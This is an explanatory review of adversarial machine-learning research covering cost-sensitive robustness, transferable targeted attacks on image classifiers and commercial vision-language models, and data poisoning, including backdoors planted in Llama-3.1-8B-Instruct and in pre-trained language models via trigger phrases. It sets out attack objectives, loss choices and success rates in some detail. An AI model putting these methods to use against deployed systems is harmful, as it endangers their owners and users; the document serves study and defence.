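One example of unequal costs is a cheque forger who gains by making digits look larger. Reading i as a larger digit j has a cost of (j − i)², so a 1 read as a 2 costs 1 and a 1 read as a 7 costs 36. Training with these costs reduced the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947 and raised the error on unaltered digits from 3.39% to 3.47%. The measure exaggerates the damage per picture. If the program can rule out neither 2 nor 7 for a picture of a 1, the picture adds 37 to the total, although the forger can obtain only one of these readings.

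Zhang and Evans acknowledge that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious cost matrix from a real security problem, and that their method works only for small networks.

### Certificates for harmful labels, and for one class

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to larger networks. It changes the earlier formula for the guaranteed distance by replacing p_B, the runner-up's share of the noisy copies, with the largest share of any harmful label. If the winning label is correct, no harmful label can have a larger share than the runner-up, so the new distance is never shorter than the standard one.

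The formula applies to any smoothed classifier, but training specifically against the harmful errors protects more pictures. On CIFAR-10, Xin and colleagues certified pictures of one class against one wrong label at a distance of 0.5. Their training method protected 92.4% of the pictures, compared with 58.0% for the best standard method, and had slightly higher overall accuracy. In a separate comparison at lower noise, their method protected 93.5% of the pictures with an overall accuracy of 80.9%, while Zhang and Evans's method protected 92.4% with an overall accuracy of 61.2%.

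Often a model's owner needs certificates for only one class. The owner of a malware detector, for example, needs proof only that malicious programs can't pass as harmless. Certifying only one class allows the model to be less stable on the other. The evaluation must also check for false alarms, because a detector that calls every program malicious would get a perfect certificate.

Xin and colleagues tested protection for a single CIFAR-10 class against all errors. The best standard method certified 27.3% of the pictures in that class, and their new training method certified 54.8%. However, an existing method reached 53.5% when they gave that class more weight in training. Most of the improvement came from this weighting, which a developer could do without the new method.

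In their test on photographs of skin lesions, they weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the opposite error. Without any attack, the standard method that was best at finding malignant lesions found 25.0% of them and the cost-sensitive method found 41.3%, although their overall accuracies were similar, at 82.7% and 83.2%. Most of the lesions were benign, so a model could miss most cancers and still have high overall accuracy.

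### Choosing the cheapest answer

An owner can also account for the harm that different errors do without retraining the network. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) uses the network's estimated probabilities to calculate the expected cost of each answer, then chooses the answer with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one. If missing a malicious program does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector should raise the alarm whenever the probability that a program is malicious exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

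They applied this rule to ImageNet networks by Xie and colleagues, with 100 randomly chosen labels as "sensitive". Labelling a sensitive object as insensitive carried a penalty of 200, and other errors carried penalties between 1 and 5. On unaltered pictures, the rule reduced one network's average penalty from 6.47 to 2.38, but it also reduced accuracy from 68.3% to 61.2%.

The researchers also designed an attack to raise the cost of even the lowest-cost answer. When the same network used its usual rule, it labelled 60.1% of the pictures correctly under this attack and 57.0% under an attack with random targets, but the average cost was 13.94 under the new attack and 8.44 under the random one. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly picked the random attack as the worst case. When the network used the lowest-cost-answer rule, the new attack raised the average cost to only 3.50.

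In this test, ten-step attacks aimed at the most harmful labels did hardly more damage than those aimed at random labels. With more steps, the attacks aimed at the most harmful labels did do more damage.

### Harmless errors and safe changes

Related research concerns which changes a classifier should have to withstand. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) calls a change safe if the picture still shows the same thing and unsafe if its true label has changed. This definition does not depend on whether a wrong answer would do harm. A blurred stop sign is still a stop sign, so the blur is safe by this definition even if it makes a car drive on.

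Per-pixel budgets can't separate the two kinds of change. In one of their examples, noise, blur and stronger colours each alter some pixel value by 240 out of 255 and leave a rose hip recognisable, while another change of the same size turns it into something else. They therefore measure how far a change moves the picture towards training pictures of other classes:

d(x, δ) = max over u of max(0, ⟨δ, u⟩) / g(u)

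Each u is a direction from the picture x to one of 50 representative pictures of another class, ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the change δ goes in that direction, and g(u) is half the distance to that picture. With a limit of 1, the change can therefore go at most halfway to any of them. On ImageNet, this limit allowed most common kinds of blur and noise and excluded changes that turned a picture into another class. It also excluded some severe weather effects that didn't change the true label.

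Muthukumar and colleagues note that the measure can account for how closely two classes are related. A complete test would need to list both the changes an attacker may make and the errors that would then do harm.

### Who decides which errors matter

The harm of each error is hard to quantify. Hartnett and colleagues ask whether missing a malignant tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false alarm. Under their rule for two labels, the system would raise the alarm when the probability of a malignant tumour reached about 9%, 1% or 0.1% respectively. But a harm set requires only a yes or no for each pair, and the company with the door lock can get those answers from its list of people who may enter. An owner who needs exact figures can repeat the calculation with several plausible values and see whether the same model still scores best. Untargeted robust accuracy doesn't avoid the problem,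 since it treats every error as equally harmful.

A more serious objection is that attackers may find harms the owner left out. The list for sudden braking covers altered speed limits but not a stop sign read as a speed limit, which the attacker in the previous section wanted. If a measurement leaves this error out, nobody learns how common it is. Leaving it out of training is worse, because the network gets no protection against it and may even become more vulnerable. The owner can combine both lists, give unlisted errors a small penalty instead of none, and publish the untargeted score next to the harm-specific one. These precautions lose some of the accuracy that a short list preserves.

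Hartnett and colleagues also point out that the attacker may not know the defender's costs. A defender shouldn't rely on this, since the attacker knows what he stands to gain.

If every owner uses a different harm set, nobody can compare published scores. Testers could solve much of this problem by recording which wrong labels they could produce for each picture, so that readers could apply their own lists. A table of average success rates for each pair of labels isn't enough. If an attacker can produce each of two harmful labels on 10% of the pictures, he can do harm on anywhere from 10% to 20% of them, depending on how much the two groups of pictures overlap. For common uses such as road signs, researchers could also agree on a few standard harm sets. They would have to choose these sets before testing, because a seller who can choose afterwards can leave out the errors his own model makes.

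## Attacks transferred from one model to another

An attacker who can't inspect a company's classifier can't directly rely on white-box success rates. He can still try a transfer attack, which he computes on his own classifier, called a surrogate, and then uses against the company's. His chance of success depends heavily on whether he needs a particular wrong label.

### Five ImageNet networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured targeted and indiscriminate attacks on the same networks. They chose 100 ImageNet pictures that all five networks labelled correctly, so that existing mistakes would not count as successful attacks. For each picture, they chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the correct one. They then computed attacks on one network and tried them on the other four.

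| Surrogate | Any wrong label on the other networks | Target label on the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% to 89% | 1% to 2% |
| ResNet-101 | 79% to 88% | 1% to 3% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% to 82% | 1% to 4% |
| VGG-16 | 78% to 95% | 1% to 2% |
| GoogLeNet | 61% to 81% | 0% to 1% |

Both attacks succeeded every time on the surrogate. When the attacker had no access to the attacked network and transferred the attack from the surrogate, the untargeted attack succeeded 80% of the time and the targeted attack 1.6%, averaged over all 20 pairs of networks.

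Liu and colleagues made large changes to the images. They set no limit per pixel, and the typical change (the root mean square) was about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack with the common ImageNet limit of 16/255 per pixel can't exceed 16 on this measure. Even larger changes didn't help the target labels transfer.

Treating the 80% as the risk of impersonation would overstate that risk about fiftyfold. The overstatement would be smaller if the intruder could pass as any employee, because 200 of the 220 labels other than his own open the lock.

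Some papers calculate transfer rates from only the pictures that fooled the surrogate. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) does this for both targeted and indiscriminate attacks. If an attack produces the target label on the surrogate for 10 of 100 pictures and on the other network for 5 of those 10, its targeted transfer rate is 50%, although the attacker gets the label he wants for only 5% of his pictures.

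### Why the target label gets lost

Each network divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each label. Write A_l for the region where the surrogate answers l, and B_l for the same region of the attacked network. With y as the correct label and t as the target, an altered picture x′ that works on both networks must satisfy

- x′ ∉ A_y and x′ ∉ B_y, if any error will do
- x′ ∈ A_t and x′ ∈ B_t, if the attacker needs t.

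An indiscriminate attack can transfer by changing the input in many directions, because it succeeds even if the two networks give different wrong answers. For a targeted attack to transfer, the networks' regions for the target class t must overlap at a point the attacker can reach.

Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave to altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish. They changed the picture along two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random one. The boundaries around the correct label nearly coincided in all five networks, so a change that made one network mislabel the picture usually made the others mislabel it too. Farther from the original picture, the networks gave different labels, even the three ResNets, which share a design. No network gave more than 21 of its 1,000 labels anywhere on the map, so changes in those directions could not produce most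 target labels.

The map covers only one photograph, but another measurement in the paper supports the same conclusion. For most pictures, the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, so a small step that raises the target's score on the surrogate barely changes it on other networks. There is still some overlap, since the attacked network gave the target label to 1.6% of the pictures, well above the 0.1% at most that would receive it if the network chose its wrong labels at random.

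### Attacking several networks at once

To find a picture that lies in the target region of an unknown network, an attacker can look for one that lies in the target regions of several known networks. Liu and colleagues computed attacks on four of their networks together and tried them on the fifth. Their program minimised

−log(Σ αᵢ pᵢ(t)) + λ × size of the change

where pᵢ(t) is the probability that network i gives the target label and αᵢ is that network's weight in the average. The fifth network gave the target label to 46% of the pictures when it was ResNet-50, 43% for ResNet-101, 38% for ResNet-152, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet.

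The average rose from 1.6% to 32%. The typical change also rose, from 23 to about 30, but larger changes alone had not helped the single-network attacks. The results for the three ResNets may overstate the attack's success, since the attack on each was computed partly on the other two. An attacker who knows nothing about the design of the victim's network should probably expect results closer to those for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The untargeted version, with a typical change of only about 17, succeeded on 94% to 100% of the pictures.

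Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they didn't know. Of the pictures computed on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2% received labels close to the target. For pictures computed on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai used different labels from ImageNet, so the researchers had to judge closeness themselves. One picture aimed at "stupa", a Buddhist monument, received the labels "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

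### More steps and a different loss

Targeted transfer was still considered extremely difficult, despite these results and the 40.2% that the winner of the 2017 competition's targeted track achieved against unseen defences. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports a mean expected rate of 0.02 and concludes that strong targeted transfer is hard to find. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) notes that earlier methods mainly served untargeted transfer, "an easier problem". Some researchers began training extra models for every target label.

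In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) attributed much of the difficulty of transferring targeted attacks to how researchers ran the experiments. Untargeted transfer attacks reach their best results within a few steps, and researchers had also limited targeted attacks to a few steps, typically 20 or fewer, although these need many more.

The usual loss also held these attacks back. Cross-entropy for a target label is −log p_t, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for t, and its gradient with respect to the target's raw score z_t is

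p_t − 1

With cross-entropy loss, the surrogate's probability for the target class, p_t, soon approaches 1. At 0.99, the gradient with respect to the target logit, z_t, is a hundredth of its largest possible size, so further steps achieve little. Zhao and colleagues used −z_t as the loss instead. Its gradient is always −1, so the attack keeps moving the picture deeper into the surrogate's target region, where it is apparently more likely to be in another network's target region too. A white-box test would not have shown this advantage, because both losses succeeded completely on the surrogate.

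They tested 1,000 pictures from the 2017 competition with the target labels supplied by its organisers and a budget of 16/255. These are some of the targeted success rates:

| Surrogate → attacked network | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Raw score, 20 steps | Raw score, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
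| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Average of all 12 pairs tested | 6% | 10% | 8% | 23% |

Neither improvement helps much alone. All these attacks also use random resizing. At each step, the program may compute the gradient on a copy of the picture with a slightly different size and position, so that the change depends less on the surrogate's peculiarities. The extra steps take little time, since 100 of them took about a second per picture on one graphics processor.

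*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reran the raw-score attack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, and got nearly the same result, 71.8%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) added a fine-tuning stage after the main attack. This raised the success of cross-entropy attacks from 11.3% to 50.3% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, but only from 3.9% to 13.6% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target. The choice of surrogate still matters more than many refinements of the attack.

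In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) object to comparing transfer attacks by their number of steps, because a real attacker has limited time and some attacks take much less time per step than others. When they compared attacks by running time instead, some achieved notably higher success rates.

### Shared weaknesses or a spoiled picture

A high untargeted transfer rate can have little to do with the surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a change of 16/255 may damage a picture enough to confuse many networks, even if they share no particular weakness. General damage is much less likely to produce a chosen label, so they use targeted transfer at 16/255 as one of their stricter tests. They also test targeted transfer at 4/255, where most attacks almost always fail, and consider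 it too strict for a main measure.

Untargeted attacks can also transfer dangerously well at 4/255. Wang and colleagues studied purifiers, programs that try to remove an attacker's changes before the picture reaches the classifier. Attacks computed through one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average. Every purifier was paired with the same classifier, so an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably succeed less often.

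They also divide the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same attacked model. If a transfer attack succeeds on 20% of pictures and a white-box attack on 40%, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio separates the protection from keeping the model secret from the model's own robustness.

### When the answer is a sentence

A vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It has no fixed list of labels, so a tester has to decide which answers count as the one the attacker wanted. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, use a second picture as the target. The attack succeeds if the model describes the altered picture much as it describes the target picture.

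Their surrogates are three versions of CLIP, an openly available model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that related ones lie close together. At each step, the program cuts a random piece out of the altered picture, usually cuts one out of the target picture too, enlarges both, and changes the altered picture to increase

cos(f(piece of altered picture), f(piece of target picture))

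averaged over the surrogates, where f gives the embedding and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The pieces cover at least half of the picture. Cropping makes the program build up recognisable details of the target instead of diffuse noise. When the researchers matched whole pictures instead, the embeddings became more similar but the attack mostly failed on the commercial models.

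The commercial model described both pictures, and a language model rated the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack counted as a success if the rating was above 0.3. The rating instructions define 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme but different descriptions, and 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. So if the target showed a child eating cake, a description of an empty party room might pass.

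With 300 steps and a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 95% of 100 pictures against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and on 94% against o1, which supports the "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle. In a larger test with 1,000 pictures, the rate for GPT-4o was 86.8%. The researchers also reported the larger test at stricter thresholds:

| Similarity required | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
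| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

A stricter threshold can only lower the success rate, but here the drop is large, from near-certain success to rare success. The row for 0.5, where the descriptions begin to share a subject, is probably the closest equivalent to producing a chosen ImageNet label. A threshold of 0.3 is looser than an exact label, and 0.9 is stricter because it requires nearly the same meaning throughout.

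An older attack that also aimed at a target picture passed the loose threshold of 0.3 at most 2% of the time on the smaller set, so unrelated descriptions seldom reach it by accident. But the choice of threshold can change which attack looks better. On Claude 3.5, a rival method, AnyAttack, was ahead at 0.3 (21.1% against 19.4%) and behind at 0.5 (4.6% against 5.5%).

As a second check on the 100 pictures, Li and colleagues listed several keywords for each target and counted how many appeared in GPT-4o's description, allowing for synonyms. The description matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the pictures, at least half for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

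*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, proposes that attacks transfer less well the more precise their target is. It estimates that there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words, compared with ten labels on CIFAR-10. An attacker who needs a model to read out one particular name or number also has a very precise target, and a similarity score of 0.3 is a poor measure of his chances.

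Li and colleagues' attack also succeeded less often with a smaller budget. At 4/255, its success rate at the loose threshold fell to 26% on GPT-4o, 11% on Gemini 2.0 and 1% on Claude 3.5.

### Commercial models in 2026

At the strict threshold of 0.9, the 2025 attack succeeds less often on newer GPT and Gemini models than on the ones in the table above, but more often on newer Claude models. Attackers have also improved their methods. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares Li and colleagues' attack with a new one on 1,000 pairs of pictures, at the same threshold:

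| Model | Attack of Li and colleagues | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 4.0% |

The Claude model was the most vulnerable of these four, whereas Claude 3.5 had been the most resistant in the table for 2025. So a good result for one model is poor evidence of how well the developer's next model will resist attacks. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason before answering didn't help either, as the new attack succeeded 15.0% of the time.

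Headline rates are much higher. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports an average of 66.7% on five models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6). On one of those versions, GPT-5.6 Luna, the new attack reached 55.7%, compared with 25.0% for the best earlier attack tested.

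A typical success counted in these rates is probably a description with the right theme or subject but wrong details. The successes can't all be nearly identical descriptions, because the average similarity in the October results was 0.54. If 66.7% of the attempts had scored 0.9 or more, the average would have been at least 0.60.

Two papers from 2026 address remaining obstacles. *One Attack to Fool Them All* says earlier methods transfer poorly because they use only the surrogate's final layer, which ties the attack too closely to that surrogate. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* looks for a single change that steers many different pictures towards the same target, so that the attacker would not need a new calculation for each picture.

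Defenders can therefore no longer cite ImageNet results from 2016 or 2021 to dismiss targeted transfer as impractical. But the new success rates don't measure the risk to a particular defender's system, because most deployed systems don't use a model to describe pictures. A moderation system might use it to decide whether a picture breaks the rules, in which case many different harmless descriptions would serve the attacker. If the system reads names from identity cards, the attacker would need one specific name. To measure the risk, a tester has to give the model the same task it performs in the deployed system and count the answers that would do harm.

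## Poisoned training data: degrading a model or planting one error

Someone in the personnel office who slips photographs into the training set of the company's face classifier might have any of four goals:

- General degradation: the classifier makes so many mistakes that the company stops using it.
- Errors on a subpopulation: it fails for one group, such as the night shift, and works for everyone else.
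- An error on one chosen input: it labels one particular outsider as the finance director.
- A backdoor: it labels anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses as the finance director. The glasses are the trigger.

### One problem with four objectives

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write poisoning as a problem with two nested parts:

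choose P to maximise A(θ*), where θ* = argmin over θ of L(D ∪ P, θ)

Here D is the clean training data and P is the poison. The attacker chooses P, and the learner then trains on D and P together, without knowing which examples are poison, to get the weights θ*. The attacker's objective A can be evaluated only after this training. Adversarial training also has two nested optimization problems, but there the attacker solves the inner one and the defender solves the outer one.

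The four goals differ only in A. In this table, V is a set of clean examples that the attacker holds out to test the attack, and L is always the loss of the trained model θ*.

| Goal | What the attacker maximises |
|---|---|
| General degradation | L(V) |
| Errors on subpopulation S | L(V inside S) − L(V outside S) |
| Label t for one chosen input z | −L(z, t) − L(V) |
| Label t whenever the trigger appears | −L(V with trigger, t) − L(V) |

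The last two rows follow the formulas in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning. The second row restates in symbols a definition from *Fragile Giants* (2024), in which the attacker minimises accuracy on the subpopulation without affecting predictions elsewhere.

Every goal except general degradation includes a term that keeps the model accurate on other inputs, which probably makes those goals easier to reach. Cinà and colleagues point out that general degradation puts the attacker in conflict with the learner, which minimises the loss on the same kind of data on which the attacker wants to maximise it. An attacker who wants a single error doesn't have this conflict. A large network can often fit a few odd examples without getting worse at anything else.

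Solving the problem takes a lot of computation. To improve a poisoned example step by step, the attacker has to know how a small change to that example would change the trained weights. Earlier methods found this by solving equations, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of weights, which rules out large networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead run a shortened training and trace its steps backwards, so the time grows with the number of steps.

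### Making a model worse in general

They first tried to raise the overall error rate of a spam filter trained on only 100 emails. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rate of two simple linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. The poisoned linear filters were not much better than no filter, which would be wrong about 39% of the time because that is the share of spam in the collection. These attackers knew the whole system, and a filter trained on so few emails is probably easier to degrade than one trained on thousands.

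On MNIST, the researchers added up to 60 poisoned digits to 1,000 clean ones, just under 6% of the total. A linear classifier then made almost twice as many errors, spread fairly evenly over the ten digits. The same number of randomly mislabelled digits did much less damage.

The attack hardly worked on a deep network. A convolutional network with over 450,000 weights learned to tell apart three digits from about 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned. Its error rate rose slightly, but not significantly, while the linear classifier's rose from 2% to 4.3% in the same setting. Poison computed for the linear classifier had no effect on the network. The test used few poisoned examples, and the researchers regard it as preliminary.

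Later attacks did degrade deep networks, but Cinà and colleagues object that these attacks alter a large part of the training set, which few attackers could do. In 2022 the researchers still considered it an open question whether poisoning could seriously degrade a deep network under practical conditions.

General degradation is also the easiest goal for a model's owner to notice. If a company hires a contractor to train its model, it will normally test the model's accuracy before paying, and a badly degraded model will fail. The survey mentions that a contractor can get around this check with sponge poisoning, which makes the model answer slowly without making more errors.

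### Errors on one group

The simplest subpopulation is a whole class. In another experiment, Muñoz-González and colleagues wanted a linear classifier to read 8s as 3s and didn't care what happened to the other digits. They labeled the 8s in the attacker's checking set as 3s and looked for poison that would lower the loss on these false labels. Adding 40 poisoned digits to 1,000 clean ones raised the error rate for 8s from about 20% to about 50%, and most of the new errors were 8s read as 3s. The error rate for 3s also rose a little.

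This attack cuts the share of 8s the classifier reads correctly from 80% to 50%. Only about one digit in ten is an 8, so the overall error rate rises by about 3 percentage points, and an owner who watched overall accuracy might blame an unlucky training run. The attack success rate, as defined for evasion, would be about 38% (30 points out of the original 80). A paper could therefore report the same attack as a 3-point rise in overall error, a 38% success rate or a 50% error rate on 8s.

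*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) extended this goal to groups that don't have their own label. The attacker picks a group by shared features, or runs a clustering program on the data and picks a cluster. He can then add members of the group with wrong labels to the training data. For the face classifier, the group might be men with beards. *Fragile Giants* places this goal between general degradation and an attack on chosen inputs, because the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which pictures the model will see.

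The attacker also doesn't have to alter those pictures. A backdoor works only if someone puts the trigger into the input, whereas a subpopulation attack causes errors on ordinary inputs from people who know nothing about it. Jagielski and colleagues argue that this makes the attack very hard to notice, and prove that under some assumptions no defence against it is possible. Cinà and colleagues say the attack works better on some subpopulations than on others, so an average over many groups would be a poor guide to the risk for bearded men.

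### An error on one chosen input

An attacker who needs only one error can hide his poison well. In a method by Shafahi and colleagues, which the survey describes, he leaves all the training labels correct. Suppose he wants the classifier to label picture z, which shows an outsider, as the finance director. He takes a real photograph x of the director and looks for a small change δ that minimises

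‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖²

where φ is the part of the network that turns a picture into a list of features. The altered photograph still looks like the director, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. To the network, however, it has nearly the same features as the outsider. When the company trains the final layer of the classifier, that layer learns to give these features the director's label, and the outsider gets it too.

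This works only if φ stays fixed. If the company trains the whole network from scratch, φ changes and the two pictures may no longer have similar features. Geiping and colleagues dealt with this by choosing poison whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's loss. Each training step that fits the poison then also moves the network towards the planted error. Cinà and colleagues report that the method works on networks trained from scratch, even with large training sets.

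An attack on a single input either succeeds or fails, so to get a success rate, a tester has to repeat the experiment with different inputs. Each trial requires new poison and a newly trained model. The tester also has to decide what "one input" means. Some attacks work on one exact image file, but an outsider at a door can't control the light or the camera angle. Muñoz-González and colleagues computed their poison on one set of examples and measured the result on others, which is closer to the outsider's problem.

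### A backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor without the nested calculation. In BadNets, an early attack by Gu and colleagues, the attacker picks random training pictures, adds a small pattern to them and changes their labels to a target label. The network learns to connect the pattern with that label. The attacker must later get the pattern into an input, so a backdoor combines poisoning with evasion.

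Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, during fine-tuning, a short additional training on selected examples. In one of their runs, 100 of the 1,000 examples paired a harmful request and a trigger phrase with a harmful answer. An equal number paired a harmful request without the trigger with a refusal, and the rest were harmless. They measured three things:

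- With the trigger, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests.
- Without the trigger, it behaved as intended on 100% of them.
- With a similar but wrong trigger, it behaved as intended on 93%.

All three figures matter to the attacker, because a model that complied with every harmful request would score 100% on the first, but its owner would notice at once.

A backdoor should also preserve the model's abilities, and testing this requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy on an easy set of science questions fell from 95% to 75% with the poison, but it fell to 50% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples without any. The researchers suspect that their narrow choice of harmless examples caused the loss.

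### Percentages of different things

These results are hard to set side by side:

| Goal | Share of training examples poisoned | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation, spam filter | 15% | Errors on all test emails | Up to 30% |
| General degradation, digits | Under 6% | Errors on all test digits | Almost doubled |
| 8s read as 3s | Under 4% | Errors on 8s | From about 20% to 50% |
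| Backdoor in a chat model | 10% | Harmful answers when the trigger is present | 96% |

The backdoor has by far the highest figure, but this doesn't make it the most damaging attack. Suppose a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly. One attacker poisons the training data so that the classifier labels only 8,500 correctly, and reports a 10-point loss of accuracy. Another wants an error on one chosen image. He tries his attack on 100 models, with a different image each time, succeeds 80 times, and reports a success rate of 80%. The first attack causes 1,000 more errors on the test images, while the second causes on average less than one error per model. But the first attack might never cause the specific error that the second attacker wants.

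The share of poisoned data has similar problems. Poison aimed at one chosen input causes a single error, while a backdoor works on every input where the attacker can put the trigger. The share also depends on the unit counted. In the spam-filter experiments of Nelson and colleagues, the poisoned emails were a small percentage of all emails but contained most of the words. Studies of language models often count pieces of text instead of documents.

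Even attacks with the same goal may not be comparable. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues observed that researchers had not tested such attacks under consistent or realistic conditions. Their own tests under such conditions showed that results depended heavily on details of the test, and that some methods might not work in realistic settings. Shafahi's method, for example, relies on a fixed φ, a detail that can decide the outcome. The paper therefore proposed standard benchmarks, but a common test can only rank attacks that pursue the same goal.

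### Which goals researchers study

Researchers favor untargeted goals in work on evasion, but not in work on poisoning. Cinà and colleagues list about 45 poisoning attacks on vision systems. Roughly 16 aim to degrade the model generally, 10 to cause errors on chosen inputs or subpopulations, and 19 to plant backdoors. The list is a selection, and a few attacks appear under more than one goal, so the counts only roughly show how much attention each goal gets.

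Most of the attacks meant to degrade a model overall target older, simpler classifiers, while nearly all the backdoors are in deep networks. This fits the difficulty Muñoz-González and colleagues had. A newer survey, Wang and Luan's *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), introduces poisoning as a way "to induce targeted model misbehavior", which largely excludes general degradation.

The few real cases in the 2022 survey also involve particular outputs. Extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels and tagged them as Jewish baby strollers, so that Google's image search would show them for that phrase. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its users. The people involved don't seem to have wanted to make the search engine or the chatbot worse at everything. But journalists are much more likely to report shocking outputs than a slight general loss of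 accuracy.

### Gibberish from 250 documents

The best-known recent result on poisoned language models comes from Souly and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a backdoor meant to make models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They did this during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

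Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 such documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings.

They measured success by perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is according to a language model:

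perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1%, the perplexity is 100. The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the average perplexities. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

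The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, when it was trained on the usual amount of data for its size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger models would require more poisoned documents. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

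Gibberish suited this purpose because it is easy to recognise automatically and a model that has only been pre-trained doesn't normally produce it. The researchers could therefore follow the attack during training. They couldn't have done this with a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. Before safety training, a model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not, so harmful output wouldn't show that the backdoor exists. They would have had to finish pre-training, carry out safety training, and then check whether the trigger undoes it, which would have taken far too much compute for 72 models.

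Gibberish is also about the least demanding goal an attacker can have, because any nonsense will do. It resembles an untargeted attack that needs a trigger. The researchers describe it as a collapse of the model's output, so they tested a second goal, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger but still writes sensible text. For this test they continued the pre-training of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion weights, from saved intermediate versions.

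Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. In one test, though, the model needed about 4,000 poisoned texts, in four batches of 1,024, before it switched language reliably. That figure isn't fairly comparable with 250, because the researchers also found that poisoned texts are less efficient when packed into a few batches than when spread thinly. When they planted the same language switch by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. Changing only the learning rate raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

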